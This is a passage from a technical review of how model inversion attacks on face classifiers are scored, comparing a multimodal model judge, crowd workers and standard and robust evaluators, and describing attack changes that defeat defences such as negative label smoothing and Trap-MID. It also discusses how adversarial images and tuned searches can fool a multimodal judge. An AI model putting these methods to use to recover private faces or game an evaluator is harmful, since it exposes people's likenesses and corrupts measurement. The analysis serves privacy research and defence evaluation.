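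The Mechanical Turk workers' ratings also show no benefit from TL-DMI. The workers accepted 74.91% of the reconstructions with it and 74.34% without it. In the earlier version of the paper, Ho and colleagues correctly concluded from these ratings that RoLSS and TTS are more effective than TL-DMI. Their conclusion that both are also more effective than LS is not quite right, because the workers accepted 62.92% of the reconstructions with LS and 64.20% with TTS, and LS clearly ranks first in the judge's scores.

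### How often the judge is wrong about reconstructions

Photographs of different people are usually easy to tell apart, but a failed reconstruction is probably a harder test for the judge because it may have the right sex, hair and face shape. Ho and colleagues therefore compared the judge's answers with people's answers on the 215 reconstructions for which at least three of four people had agreed.

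The judge accepted 59 of the 62 faces that people accepted (95.16%) and 35 of the 153 that people rejected (22.88%). This false-positive rate was about five times as high as the judge's rate on real photographs. People had rejected more than a third of the 94 faces the judge accepted.

In a separate comparison, the judge had a false-positive rate of 15.13% and the evaluation model had one of 43.70%. These rates match 18 and 52 out of 119 rejected faces, so they must come from a different set of images than the 153. With samples this small, the difference between the judge's two rates could be chance. The judge made about a third as many false positives as the evaluation model, and this comparison is more informative because both scored the same 119 faces.

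The judge's own score is therefore probably too high as well. Its error rates on the 215 faces can be used to correct the 28.37% for the Plug and Play Attack:

(0.2837 − 0.2288) / (0.9516 − 0.2288) ≈ 7.6%

With the lower false-positive rate of 15.13%, the result is 16.5%. Both estimates are rough, but they are much less sensitive to small errors than a correction of attack accuracy. An error of one point in the judge's score changes the result by only 1.4 points, because the judge's two acceptance rates are far apart. For PLGMI on CelebA, the same correction lowers the score only slightly, from 73.73% to about 70%.

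The main weakness of this correction is that it applies one pair of error rates to every attack. The painted faces show that the rates cannot be the same for every attack. The judge accepted 1.56% of these faces, so its false-positive rate on them is at most 1.56%, unless it accepts bad faces more readily than good ones. A better correction would need a few hundred human labels for each set-up.

These error rates exclude the 85 faces on which people did not agree. Those faces are presumably the hardest cases, and the judge still had to answer "yes" or "no" to each.

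### Painted faces and dogs

The 1.56% for painted faces could mean that the attack failed to recover the person, or that the judge rejected good likenesses because they look like paintings. The judge's prompt lists ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses as differences to allow for, but not brushstrokes.

Several results suggest that style affects the judge's scores. When the generator was trained on FFHQ photographs, the judge gave the same attack on the same target model a score of 34%. The Mechanical Turk workers' ratings fell much less, from 76.88% to 62.14%. The judge also gave consistently higher scores when the generator was trained on CelebA than when it was trained on FFHQ, although both datasets consist of photographs. PLGMI, for example, scored about 74% with CelebA and about 49% with FFHQ. The CelebA reconstructions probably resemble the reference photographs more closely in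 framing and lighting, which could make the judge more likely to accept them.

But a generator trained on suitable pictures should also be better at producing the right face, and Struppek and colleagues had already suspected that the art collection lacks the necessary variety. The larger FaceNet distances they measured with the art collection can't be used to tell the explanations apart, because a painted style may also increase FaceNet distance.

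A simple test would be to turn real photographs of the FaceScrub celebrities into paintings with an image editor that preserves their features. If the judge still matched most of the paintings to the right person, the reconstructions must have failed because they didn't look like the right person. If it rejected most of the paintings, the 1.56% would be weak evidence about privacy, since a painted portrait can still identify someone.

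The wording of the question can matter just as much. On Stanford Dogs, a collection of photographs of 120 breeds, the judge's success rate was 35.00% in one version of the paper and 74.58% in a later one. The most likely reason is a change in the question. Each class in this dataset is a breed, so an attack on "beagle" succeeds if it produces any convincing beagle. A judge asked whether two pictures show the same individual would correctly reject a different beagle. The final version has a separate prompt that describes the judge as an expert in dog breed recognition. With this prompt, the judge accepted 90.08% of real pairs of the same breed and only 1.25% of pairs of different breeds. New reconstructions could also have contributed to the change, but the example shows that a success rate can easily double without the images necessarily being better.

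### When people answer the same question

Ho and colleagues call human judgement the gold standard, but their two human studies are hard to reconcile. In the 21 undefended set-ups that the workers and the judge both scored, the workers accepted between 54% and 79% of the reconstructions. For the Plug and Play Attack on the ResNet-18, the workers accepted 67.50% and the judge accepted 28.37%. The correction based on the other human study lowers the judge's figure to somewhere between 8% and 17%.

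In the smaller study, people clearly accepted 62 of the 300 reconstructions. Counting all 85 disputed ones as successes would raise the success rate to only 49%, still below the lowest of the workers' 21 ratings. The 300 images had a different mix of attacks, but the workers' ratings varied so little between attacks that the mix probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The workers' answers are also almost unrelated to the evaluation model's. For Chen and colleagues' attack on IR152 with a generator trained on FFHQ, the evaluation model accepted 52.20% of the faces that the workers accepted and 52.21% of those that they rejected. The evaluation model is unreliable, but it agreed somewhat better with the judge. In 17 of the 21 set-ups, the gap between its two acceptance rates was wider when the judge supplied the labels. This may be because the workers' labels contain more random error, or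 because the judge and the evaluation model share some mistakes.

A second study with crowd workers gives stronger evidence of random error. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, inverted models that take an image and a question and answer in words. They trained four such models to answer the question "Who is the person in the image?" with the right name. The attack adjusts a StyleGAN2 latent vector until the model is likely to produce the chosen name. A name consists of several tokens (words or pieces of words), and the attack gives more weight to the tokens for which the model attends more to the image.

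They scored the reconstructions in three ways, using the same kind of judge and Inception-v3 as the evaluation model. The table also gives the FaceNet distance to the private photographs, where lower is better.

| Target model and private data | Evaluation model | Judge | Workers | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6, FaceScrub | 37.62% | 61.01% | 56.93% | 0.727 |
| MiniGPT-v2, FaceScrub | 14.62% | 47.92% | 57.22% | 0.904 |
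| InternVL2.5, FaceScrub | 25.05% | 55.05% | 53.42% | 0.919 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, FaceScrub | 13.21% | 32.03% | 54.48% | 1.131 |
| LLaVA-v1.6, CelebA | 45.25% | 67.05% | 61.21% | 0.800 |
| LLaVA-v1.6, Stanford Dogs | 56.15% | 78.13% | 55.42% | – |

The small variation in the workers' ratings is more striking than the 61.21% that Nguyen, Ho and colleagues stress as a sign of how serious the leak is. The reconstructions from Qwen2.5-VL are much further from the private photographs than those from LLaVA-v1.6, and both the judge and the evaluation model gave them far lower scores, but the workers' ratings fell by only 2.5 points. Workers who looked carefully should have noticed the difference. Some may have guessed, or accepted any face of the right sex and roughly the right age.

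Interpreting ratings like these requires knowing how often the same workers answer "yes" to a real photograph of a stranger. A score of 55% means that the attack recovered very few faces if they do so 50% of the time, but about half if they do so 5% of the time. Mixing such photographs into the task would add little work and would also identify workers who answer at random.

The workers may have rated the dog images low for a different reason. If they were asked whether the images showed the same individual, as they were for faces, some may have rejected images of the correct breed because they clearly showed a different dog.

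On faces, the evaluation model gave the lowest scores of the three, although it had given the highest for most attacks on ordinary classifiers. This fits the transfer explanation, because an Inception-v3 trained to tell 530 people apart has much less in common with a large model that writes out names than with a ResNet-18 trained on the same task. Fewer false patterns should carry over, and a standard evaluation model may then miss real successes as well as reject false ones.

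### Whether the judge can be fooled

The judge's high scores for these attacks also need explaining. The judge accepted 61% of the faces recovered from LLaVA-v1.6 but only 28% of those the Plug and Play Attack recovered from a ResNet-18, although both attacks used a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ and targeted people from FaceScrub. By FaceNet distance, the faces from LLaVA-v1.6 (0.727) were no closer to the private photographs than those Struppek and colleagues had recovered from a ResNeSt-101 (0.720).

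The attack on LLaVA-v1.6 may be better at recovering the features that both the judge and people rely on. But LLaVA-v1.6 and Gemini are both multimodal models, so false patterns that work on one may also work on the other. The judge would then have the same problem as the evaluation model. Careful human labels for a few hundred of these faces could settle the question.

An altered image that fools one multimodal model can also fool others. In *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues altered photographs using only a publicly available model, then showed them to other multimodal models that their attack could not access. Scores for how well the models' captions matched the photographs fell by 58% on average, and accuracy on questions about the images fell by 32%. Many multimodal models start from similar image encoders, which turn the picture into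 numbers for the language model, so they may inherit similar weaknesses.

This attack only had to produce a wrong answer of some kind, whereas a false success requires a "yes" for one particular person. Li and colleagues note that earlier attacks aimed at a chosen description often changed the answer only slightly, for example from "apple" to "food". Their experiments also used faint changes to photographs, but a generated face can differ from the real one by any amount. The results therefore show that multimodal models have this kind of weakness, but not how often it would lead a model to accept a failed reconstruction.

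An attacker cannot easily optimise a face against the judge directly, because the judge's prompt includes four private photographs of the target, and an attacker who had those would not need the attack. The attacker could still add a public multimodal model to the search, much as LOMMA adds distilled classifiers, and look for faces that the model rates as convincing.

Researchers who develop attacks are in a different position, because they own the benchmark and have the photographs. If they use the judge's score to choose their loss, step size and final selection, they will gradually favour methods that score well with the judge, including through its mistakes, even if they don't intend to. The false-positive rates of 15% and 23% come from attacks that were not tuned against Gemini, and the rates could be much higher for attacks that were. People would therefore have to check a fresh sample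 for every new attack, preferably alongside a second judge that was not used to develop it.

*SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses language models in place of human judgement, to compare ten reconstruction attacks. It defines the attacker's goal as recovering the training dataset itself. This is more demanding than the question put to Gemini, because a face can clearly show the right person without matching any photograph the target model was trained on.

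Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, decided against replacing the evaluation model with a multimodal one. They use multimodal models to describe reconstructions and guess their labels, but test them only on broad categories such as animals and vehicles because these models are weaker at fine distinctions, such as telling two similar faces apart. To make their evaluation model more independent, they train it on different images from those used to train the target model.

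For faces, that would require a second collection of photographs of the same people. It should remove false matches that depend on details of particular training photographs, such as a background or a hairstyle from one event. It would remove fewer of the false matches caused by the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe, because a pattern that does help to identify someone will probably appear in both collections.

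## Scoring the same reconstructions with a standard and a robust evaluator

Researchers can also change how the evaluation model is trained while keeping the same training photographs. Smith and colleagues trained a robust evaluator on adversarially perturbed images so that it would rely less on non-robust features, then used it and a standard evaluator to score the same saved reconstructions. Reconstructions from an undefended target model scored 82.3% with the standard evaluator and 46.3% with the robust one. For a target model that had undergone strong adversarial training, the scores were 43.0% with the standard evaluator and 90.1% with the robust one. Smith and colleagues also strengthened the attack, and concluded that standard evaluations understate leakage, whereas Ho and colleagues had concluded that they overstate it.

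### Leakage and non-robust features

The experiments build on *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026), which examines what makes a classifier easy to invert. Many defences are based on the assumption that the model stores too much information about its training images. One of them, BiDO, penalises statistical dependence between the images and the model's internal features. Torp and colleagues found that this dependence was no lower in a model trained with BiDO than in an undefended one. When they changed the penalty so that the dependence fell sharply in most layers, attack accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 78.0% at the usual setting.

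They also deleted about 98% of the pixels in every training photograph before training. The attack still scored 59.2%, close to the 63.4% for a model of similar accuracy trained on whole photographs. In a third experiment, they shuffled the labels. The model memorised almost all of the shuffled labels, but the reconstructions were far from the training photographs. This result is weaker evidence because a shuffled class contains photographs of many people, so there is no single face to recover.

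They propose instead that leakage depends on how much the model relies on robust features. They measured each model's robust accuracy, the share of test photographs it still classifies correctly after an attack changes every pixel by up to ε. All the models scored 0% at the usual ε of 8/255, so the tests used smaller values of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. The smallest is about a four-hundredth of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

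A regression on these three figures and the accuracy on unmodified photographs predicted attack accuracy closely, with a pseudo-R² of 0.952. The regression covered undefended models and models defended with BiDO, TL-DMI (which freezes the early layers) or MID (which limits how much information about the image reaches the output).

This regression fits five coefficients to only 18 models, and the coefficients are unstable. In the original fit, accuracy on unmodified photographs (clean accuracy) had almost no effect once robust accuracy was known. When Smith and colleagues fitted the same formula to a partly different set of 16 models, clean accuracy had the largest coefficient, and the coefficient for the smallest perturbation turned negative. The data support some link between robustness and leakage, but they do not show which perturbation size matters or that clean accuracy is irrelevant.

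An experiment in which Torp and colleagues deliberately shifted models towards non-robust features is more convincing. Their "anti-adversarial training" minimises

L(x, y) + λ · L(x + δ, y′)

Let x be a photograph of person y, y′ another person picked at random, and δ a faint perturbation that makes the current model output y′. This method teaches the model to treat δ as evidence for y′, much like the relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues, whereas ordinary adversarial training teaches it to ignore δ. The researchers trained ten ResNet-152 models, adding the second term for a randomly chosen half. The term lowered attack accuracy from 84% to 6.5%.

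In the later experiments, a model trained this way classified 94.1% of unmodified photographs correctly, close to the undefended model's 94.3%. Its accuracy dropped to 11.9% under the smallest perturbation.

The standard evaluator accepted only 5.8% of the reconstructions, so there were few false successes. More might have been expected, because the target model relies on invisible patterns that the attack could put into a wrong face and a standard evaluator might recognise. Perhaps the generator cannot produce such fine patterns. Or the evaluator may have learned different ones, since the perturbations came from the model being trained and not from an ordinary classifier. A target model's reliance on non-robust features is therefore not enough to produce false successes, because the evaluator must also use the same features and the generator must be able to produce them.

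In an earlier study, *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training made classifiers of small CIFAR-10 photographs easier to invert. They argued that inputs that strongly activate a class but "lack semantic meaning" dominate an ordinary model's input space, so an attack usually ends at one of them. These inputs are Type I examples in the broad sense.

### The same images, two scores

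Both evaluators in the test by Smith and colleagues are Inception-v3 networks trained to recognize the same people as the target model. The robust one was trained on images perturbed by up to 0.031 per pixel. The standard evaluator correctly identifies 96.9% of real FaceScrub photographs, and the robust one 93.3%. On CelebA, the figures are 91.2% and 83.4%.

The reconstructions came from the standard Plug and Play Attack on ResNet-152 target models. The table gives attack accuracy for some of the 13 models:

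| Target model | FaceScrub, standard evaluator | FaceScrub, robust evaluator | CelebA, standard evaluator | CelebA, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 49.4% | 36.2% | 38.7% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 31.1% |
| Weaker adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% | 41.5% | 71.3% |
| Stronger adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% |

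The robust evaluator's error rate on real FaceScrub photographs is 3.6 points higher than the standard evaluator's, which can hardly explain a 36-point drop. On CelebA, the undefended model's score rises by about six points, even though the robust evaluator makes almost twice as many mistakes on real photographs as the standard one.

The two datasets also differ in this way for an undefended DenseNet-169. Switching from the standard to the robust evaluator lowers its score from 89.0% to 64.1% on FaceScrub but raises it from 50.3% to 68.1% on CelebA. The reason is unclear. One guess is that the standard CelebA evaluator may have less in common with the target models, because it started from the weights of the standard FaceScrub evaluator and they started from ImageNet weights. The CelebA results do show that robust evaluators don't always give ordinary models lower scores.

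### How shared features can push the score either way

A reconstruction tends to contain the features the target model uses to recognise the person, so an evaluator that uses the same features will tend to accept it. A standard target model and a standard evaluator may share invisible patterns as well as visible features. In that case a robust evaluator gives a lower score than the standard one, because it should ignore most of the invisible patterns. Reconstructions from an adversarially trained target model contain mostly coarse, visible features. A robust evaluator relies on these too, but a standard one may not find the fine patterns it normally detects in photographs of that person, in which case the robust evaluator gives the higher score.

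The two scores cannot show which evaluator is right. Here are two invented sets of rates that both reproduce the scores for the strongly adversarially trained FaceScrub model:

| | Standard evaluator misses good faces | Robust evaluator accepts wrong faces |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 90% | 40% |
| Standard evaluator, TPR and FPR | 47% and 7% | 85% and 15% |
| Standard score | 43.0% | 43.0% |
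| Robust evaluator, TPR and FPR | 98% and 19% | 97% and 85.5% |
| Robust score | 90.1% | 90.1% |

In the first case, the attack recovers nearly everyone, and the standard evaluator misses half of them. In the second case, the attack recovers fewer than half, and the robust evaluator has the same problem that Ho and colleagues found in standard evaluators.

Smith and colleagues say they treat neither evaluator as the truth. Yet they conclude that the standard score "significantly understates leakage" for target models that rely on robust features. That follows only if the robust evaluator is more accurate. By the same reasoning, the standard evaluator overstates the leakage of the undefended FaceScrub model by 36 points, but they give this result much less attention.

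FaceNet provides a third measure, since it was not trained to identify these particular people. The average FaceNet distance from a reconstruction to the closest private photograph was 0.758 for weaker adversarial training, 0.806 for the undefended model and 0.849 for stronger adversarial training. By this measure, the weaker version leaks more than the undefended model, which matches the robust evaluator's result, and the stronger version leaks less, which matches the standard evaluator's. The differences are small, but they do not support the robust evaluator's score for the stronger version, which is almost twice the undefended model's.

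The robust evaluator is also unusually similar to that target model, since both were adversarially trained on the same people with the same perturbation limit of 0.031. Robust classifiers are also prone to Type I errors, so if one robust network gives a high score to images made against another, that score needs independent confirmation.

For the undefended model, the robust score is probably more accurate. Ho and colleagues' multimodal judge accepted 30% of the faces that the same attack produced against a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub. If that rate also holds for the reconstructions here, the standard evaluator accepted at least 75% of the wrong faces, while the robust one may have accepted as few as 23%. Even 23% is a lot, so adversarial training would only partly solve the problem.

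### Negative label smoothing as a defence

The other half of the argument concerns the attack. One of the defences that looked best under the standard attack is negative label smoothing, from Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*. Ordinary training asks the model to give the correct person a probability of 1 and everyone else 0. Label smoothing changes the targets to

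(1 − α) · y + α / C

where y is the original list of ones and zeros and C is the number of classes. With three classes and α = 0.3, the targets (1, 0, 0) become (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With α = −0.3, they become (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). No probability can reach 1.2, so training keeps pushing the model towards greater confidence.

Struppek and colleagues illustrate the effect with points in a plane that belong to three classes. They started from a point in one class and moved it until the model was at least 95% confident that it belonged to another. With ordinary labels, the point took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point of the new class. With positive smoothing, it took 3,113 steps but ended 0.65 units away. With negative smoothing, it took 53 steps and stopped near the boundary between the classes, far from the training data.

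Negative smoothing thus makes the target model's false positives easier to reach, and the attack stops at one of them. In a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, negative smoothing lowered attack accuracy from 94.3% to 14.3%, while the model's accuracy on real photographs fell from 94.9% to 91.5%. Most of these false positives evidently did not fool the evaluation model, or attack accuracy would have stayed high.

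An attack that stops early does not prove that the information is gone, because an attacker who keeps searching may still find the person's face.

### Changing the loss and the step size

Smith and colleagues tested this with two adapted versions of the Plug and Play Attack. Both replaced the Poincaré loss with cross-entropy, one with negative smoothing and one without, and multiplied the initial step size by ten. The generator and the target models stayed the same. For each target model, they report the highest score among the standard attack and the two adapted versions.

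On FaceScrub, the highest score was 1.16 to 6.59 times the standard attack's score for every ResNet-152 model except the one with anti-adversarial training, whose score did not change. Negative label smoothing had the largest increase, from 10.5% to 69.2%. The negative smoothing in the loss contributed to this increase, since plain cross-entropy with the same larger steps reached only 46.7%. According to Smith and colleagues, the inventors of the defence had tried a different loss and a larger step size separately, but never together.

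The adapted versions are not better in every setting. On CelebA, their highest score against negative label smoothing was 35.9%, barely above the standard attack's 34.0%. When Smith and colleagues made the same changes to IF-GMI, an attack that also uses the generator's internal features, the score against negative label smoothing rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. But on the undefended model, the better of the two adapted versions scored 90.8%, down from 97.6%. A large part of the gain therefore comes from finding settings that suit a particular attack and defence. This is still a fair way to test a defence, since a real attacker can also try several settings.

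### How much of the rise could be false

A more effective search against the target model can produce better likenesses, more convincing false positives, or both. The next table shows how the version with negative smoothing and larger steps affected three measures.

| Target model and data | Standard evaluator | Robust evaluator | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, FaceScrub | 82.3% → 96.9% | 46.3% → 76.4% | 0.806 → 0.712 |
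| TL-DMI, FaceScrub | 15.1% → 45.9% | 13.1% → 33.8% | 1.088 → 0.954 |
| Negative label smoothing, FaceScrub | 10.5% → 69.2% | 6.9% → 47.6% | 1.217 → 0.796 |
| Weaker adversarial training, CelebA | 41.5% → 56.9% | 71.3% → 67.1% | 0.822 → 0.863 |
| Stronger adversarial training, CelebA | 26.6% → 36.4% | 73.4% → 70.3% | 0.887 → 0.911 |

In the three FaceScrub rows, all the measures improve, so the adapted attack probably recovered more of these people's real features. If it had only found more of the non-robust features that ordinary classifiers share, the robust score should have stayed about the same.

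In the two CelebA rows, by contrast, the standard score rises by 10 to 15 points, but the robust score falls and the faces move further from the private photographs. These gains may well be mostly false successes. An evaluation that reported only standard attack accuracy would count them as additional leakage.

For negative label smoothing on FaceScrub, we can roughly estimate the true success rate by comparing the defended model with the undefended one. Under the adapted attack, the defended model's faces have a robust score of 47.6% and a FaceNet distance of 0.796. The undefended model's faces under the standard attack have almost the same values, 46.3% and 0.806. If the two sets are about equally good likenesses, the judge should accept about 30% of each. It accepted about 11% of the faces that the standard attack produced from a ResNet-101 with this defence. The adapted attack would then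 have roughly tripled the true success rate, while standard attack accuracy rose more than sixfold.

This estimate combines different target models and assumes that FaceNet and the robust evaluator measure likeness reasonably well. Tang and colleagues showed that FaceNet can be fooled too. The estimate also doesn't account for the judge's false positives, and doing so would lower both figures.

Training a new classifier on the reconstructions alone and testing it on the real private photographs cannot separate false successes from real ones either. Struppek and colleagues found that such a classifier got 61.2% of the photographs right when the reconstructions came from an undefended model, and 16.5% when they came from one with negative label smoothing. A high score could come from invisible patterns in the reconstructions, since the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on relabelled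 images also classified real images fairly well.

### False features planted on purpose

Trap-MID deliberately gives the attack something false to find. For each person y, the defender creates a faint pattern k_y, the trigger, and blends it into training photographs of all sorts of people:

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · k_y

The model learns to label every such image as person y. In the FaceScrub experiments of Smith and colleagues, α is 0.007, so the trigger changes each pixel by less than two of the 255 brightness steps. During training, a discriminator is trained to distinguish the altered photographs from normal ones, and the defender adjusts the triggers to make it misclassify them. The triggers must look natural because a generator that can only produce natural-looking images would never reproduce an obviously artificial pattern.

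An attack meant to reconstruct person 12 can now raise the target model's score by adding the trigger to anybody's face, which produces a planted Type I example. *Trap-MID* reports that the defence lowered the accuracy of the pseudo-label-guided attack on a VGG16 from 95.8% to 6.2%. A detector that flags 5% of normal photographs found signs of a trigger in 78.7% of the reconstructions.

The evaluation model rejects these faces because it never learned the planted triggers. But both models can learn the non-robust features in the photographs themselves. The target model accepts a wrong face with either kind of feature, but only the shared features produce false successes, because the evaluation model accepts the face too.

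The defence had a known weakness from the start. When its inventors also steered the attack towards the internal features of ordinary faces in public photographs, the attack's accuracy rose to 74.3%. When the photographs came from a different source, the same change raised accuracy only from 0.9% to 21.9%.

Smith and colleagues' attack used no information about triggers. On a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, the new loss and larger steps still raised attack accuracy against Trap-MID from 40.1% to 87.3%. Plain cross-entropy with larger steps reached 85.1%, so negative smoothing was not essential. Larger steps may move the search past the trigger before it settles there, but the experiment does not separate the effects of step size and loss.

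Much of the increase is probably real. The robust score rose from 23.2% to 65.5%, and the FaceNet distance fell from 0.980 to 0.777. If the attack had only found the triggers more often, neither measure should have improved.

Smith and colleagues point out that Trap-MID leaks more under the adapted attack than an undefended model does under the standard one. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the undefended model's score also rises under the adapted attack, to 96.9%. On CelebA, Trap-MID still held the adapted attack to 30.2%, compared with 69.5% for the undefended model, so the defence offers some protection, though much less than it first seemed to.

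### Whether a better fit supports the robust evaluator

Smith and colleagues also use the two changes to extend the link between robustness and leakage. They fitted the regression to the undefended models and the three original defences, then predicted the leakage of 32 models with other defences or training methods:

| Attack | Evaluator | Pseudo-R² on the 32 models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.598 |
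| Adapted | Standard | 0.655 |
| Standard | Robust | 0.701 |
| Adapted | Robust | 0.740 |

They interpret the better fit as a sign that the standard attack and evaluator had hidden a general trade-off between privacy and robustness. This is reasonable for the adapted attacks, because negative label smoothing and Trap-MID had looked like exceptions to the trade-off, but both leak much more when the attack is adapted to them.

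The improvement in fit from the robust evaluator is harder to interpret. Adversarially trained models have by far the highest robust accuracy, so the regression predicts high leakage for them, and the robust evaluator gives them high scores. This would improve the fit whether the attack recovered the right faces or the evaluator accepted wrong ones because it shares features with the target model, so the better fit is not evidence that the robust scores are correct.

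### Overstated and understated leakage

The two papers' claims are compatible because they change different parts of the measurement. Ho and colleagues keep the attack fixed and replace the evaluation model with a judge to estimate the true success rate for a given set of reconstructions. They claim that fewer of those reconstructions show the right person than the standard score suggests. Smith and colleagues examine how high the true success rate can get, and their central claim is that a better attack recovers more people than the standard attack does.

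For a FaceScrub model trained with negative label smoothing, the standard attack scores 10.5% under the standard evaluator. The adapted attack raises that score to 69.2%, but perhaps only 30% of its faces are real likenesses. If so, 10.5% understates what an attacker can recover and 69.2% overstates it.

For undefended models, the standard score of 82.3% could be too high even for the stronger, adapted attack. The judge accepted 30% under the standard attack, so the adapted attack would have to recover almost three times as many people to match that score. The better robust score and FaceNet distance make some increase likely, but neither shows how large it is.

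Ranking the defences also requires correcting both the attack and the evaluator. Ho and colleagues re-scored the defended models only under the standard attack, where negative label smoothing ranked first. Under the adapted attacks, negative label smoothing has a higher attack success rate on the standard evaluator than four of the other seven defences that Smith and colleagues tested on FaceScrub. Neither paper measures how many faces a suitable attack recovers according to a reliable evaluator, which anyone choosing a defence would need to know.

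### What people could settle

A human check would be most informative on the images where the evaluators disagree. For the strongly adversarially trained FaceScrub model, the robust evaluator's score was 47 percentage points higher than the standard one's, so it must have accepted at least 47% of the reconstructions while the standard one rejected them. If people recognised the right person in most of those faces, the standard evaluator would be missing real leakage. If they rejected most of them, the robust evaluator would be producing false successes of its own.

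The undefended model allows the opposite test, because the standard evaluator accepted, and the robust one rejected, at least 36% of its reconstructions. A random sample of 200 faces from each group would be enough to estimate the share that people accept to within about seven percentage points. Raters should also see real photographs of the same person and of similar-looking strangers, without knowing which are which, to reveal the kind of careless answers that may have distorted the earlier ratings by crowd workers.

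The same raters should compare faces from the standard and adapted attacks. For negative label smoothing, their answers would directly show whether the true success rate rises to about 30%, to nearly 70%, or hardly at all.

The comparison should also include TL-DMI, because the existing measures disagree most about it. Under the standard attack on FaceScrub, it appears to prevent most of the leakage according to both evaluators and FaceNet. But Ho and colleagues' judge and crowd workers found almost as many good likenesses with this defence as without it, although on a different ResNet. If careful raters agreed with the judge, the robust evaluator and FaceNet would both be missing likenesses that people can see. The improvements in those two measures under the adapted attacks would then be much weaker evidence of additional leakage.
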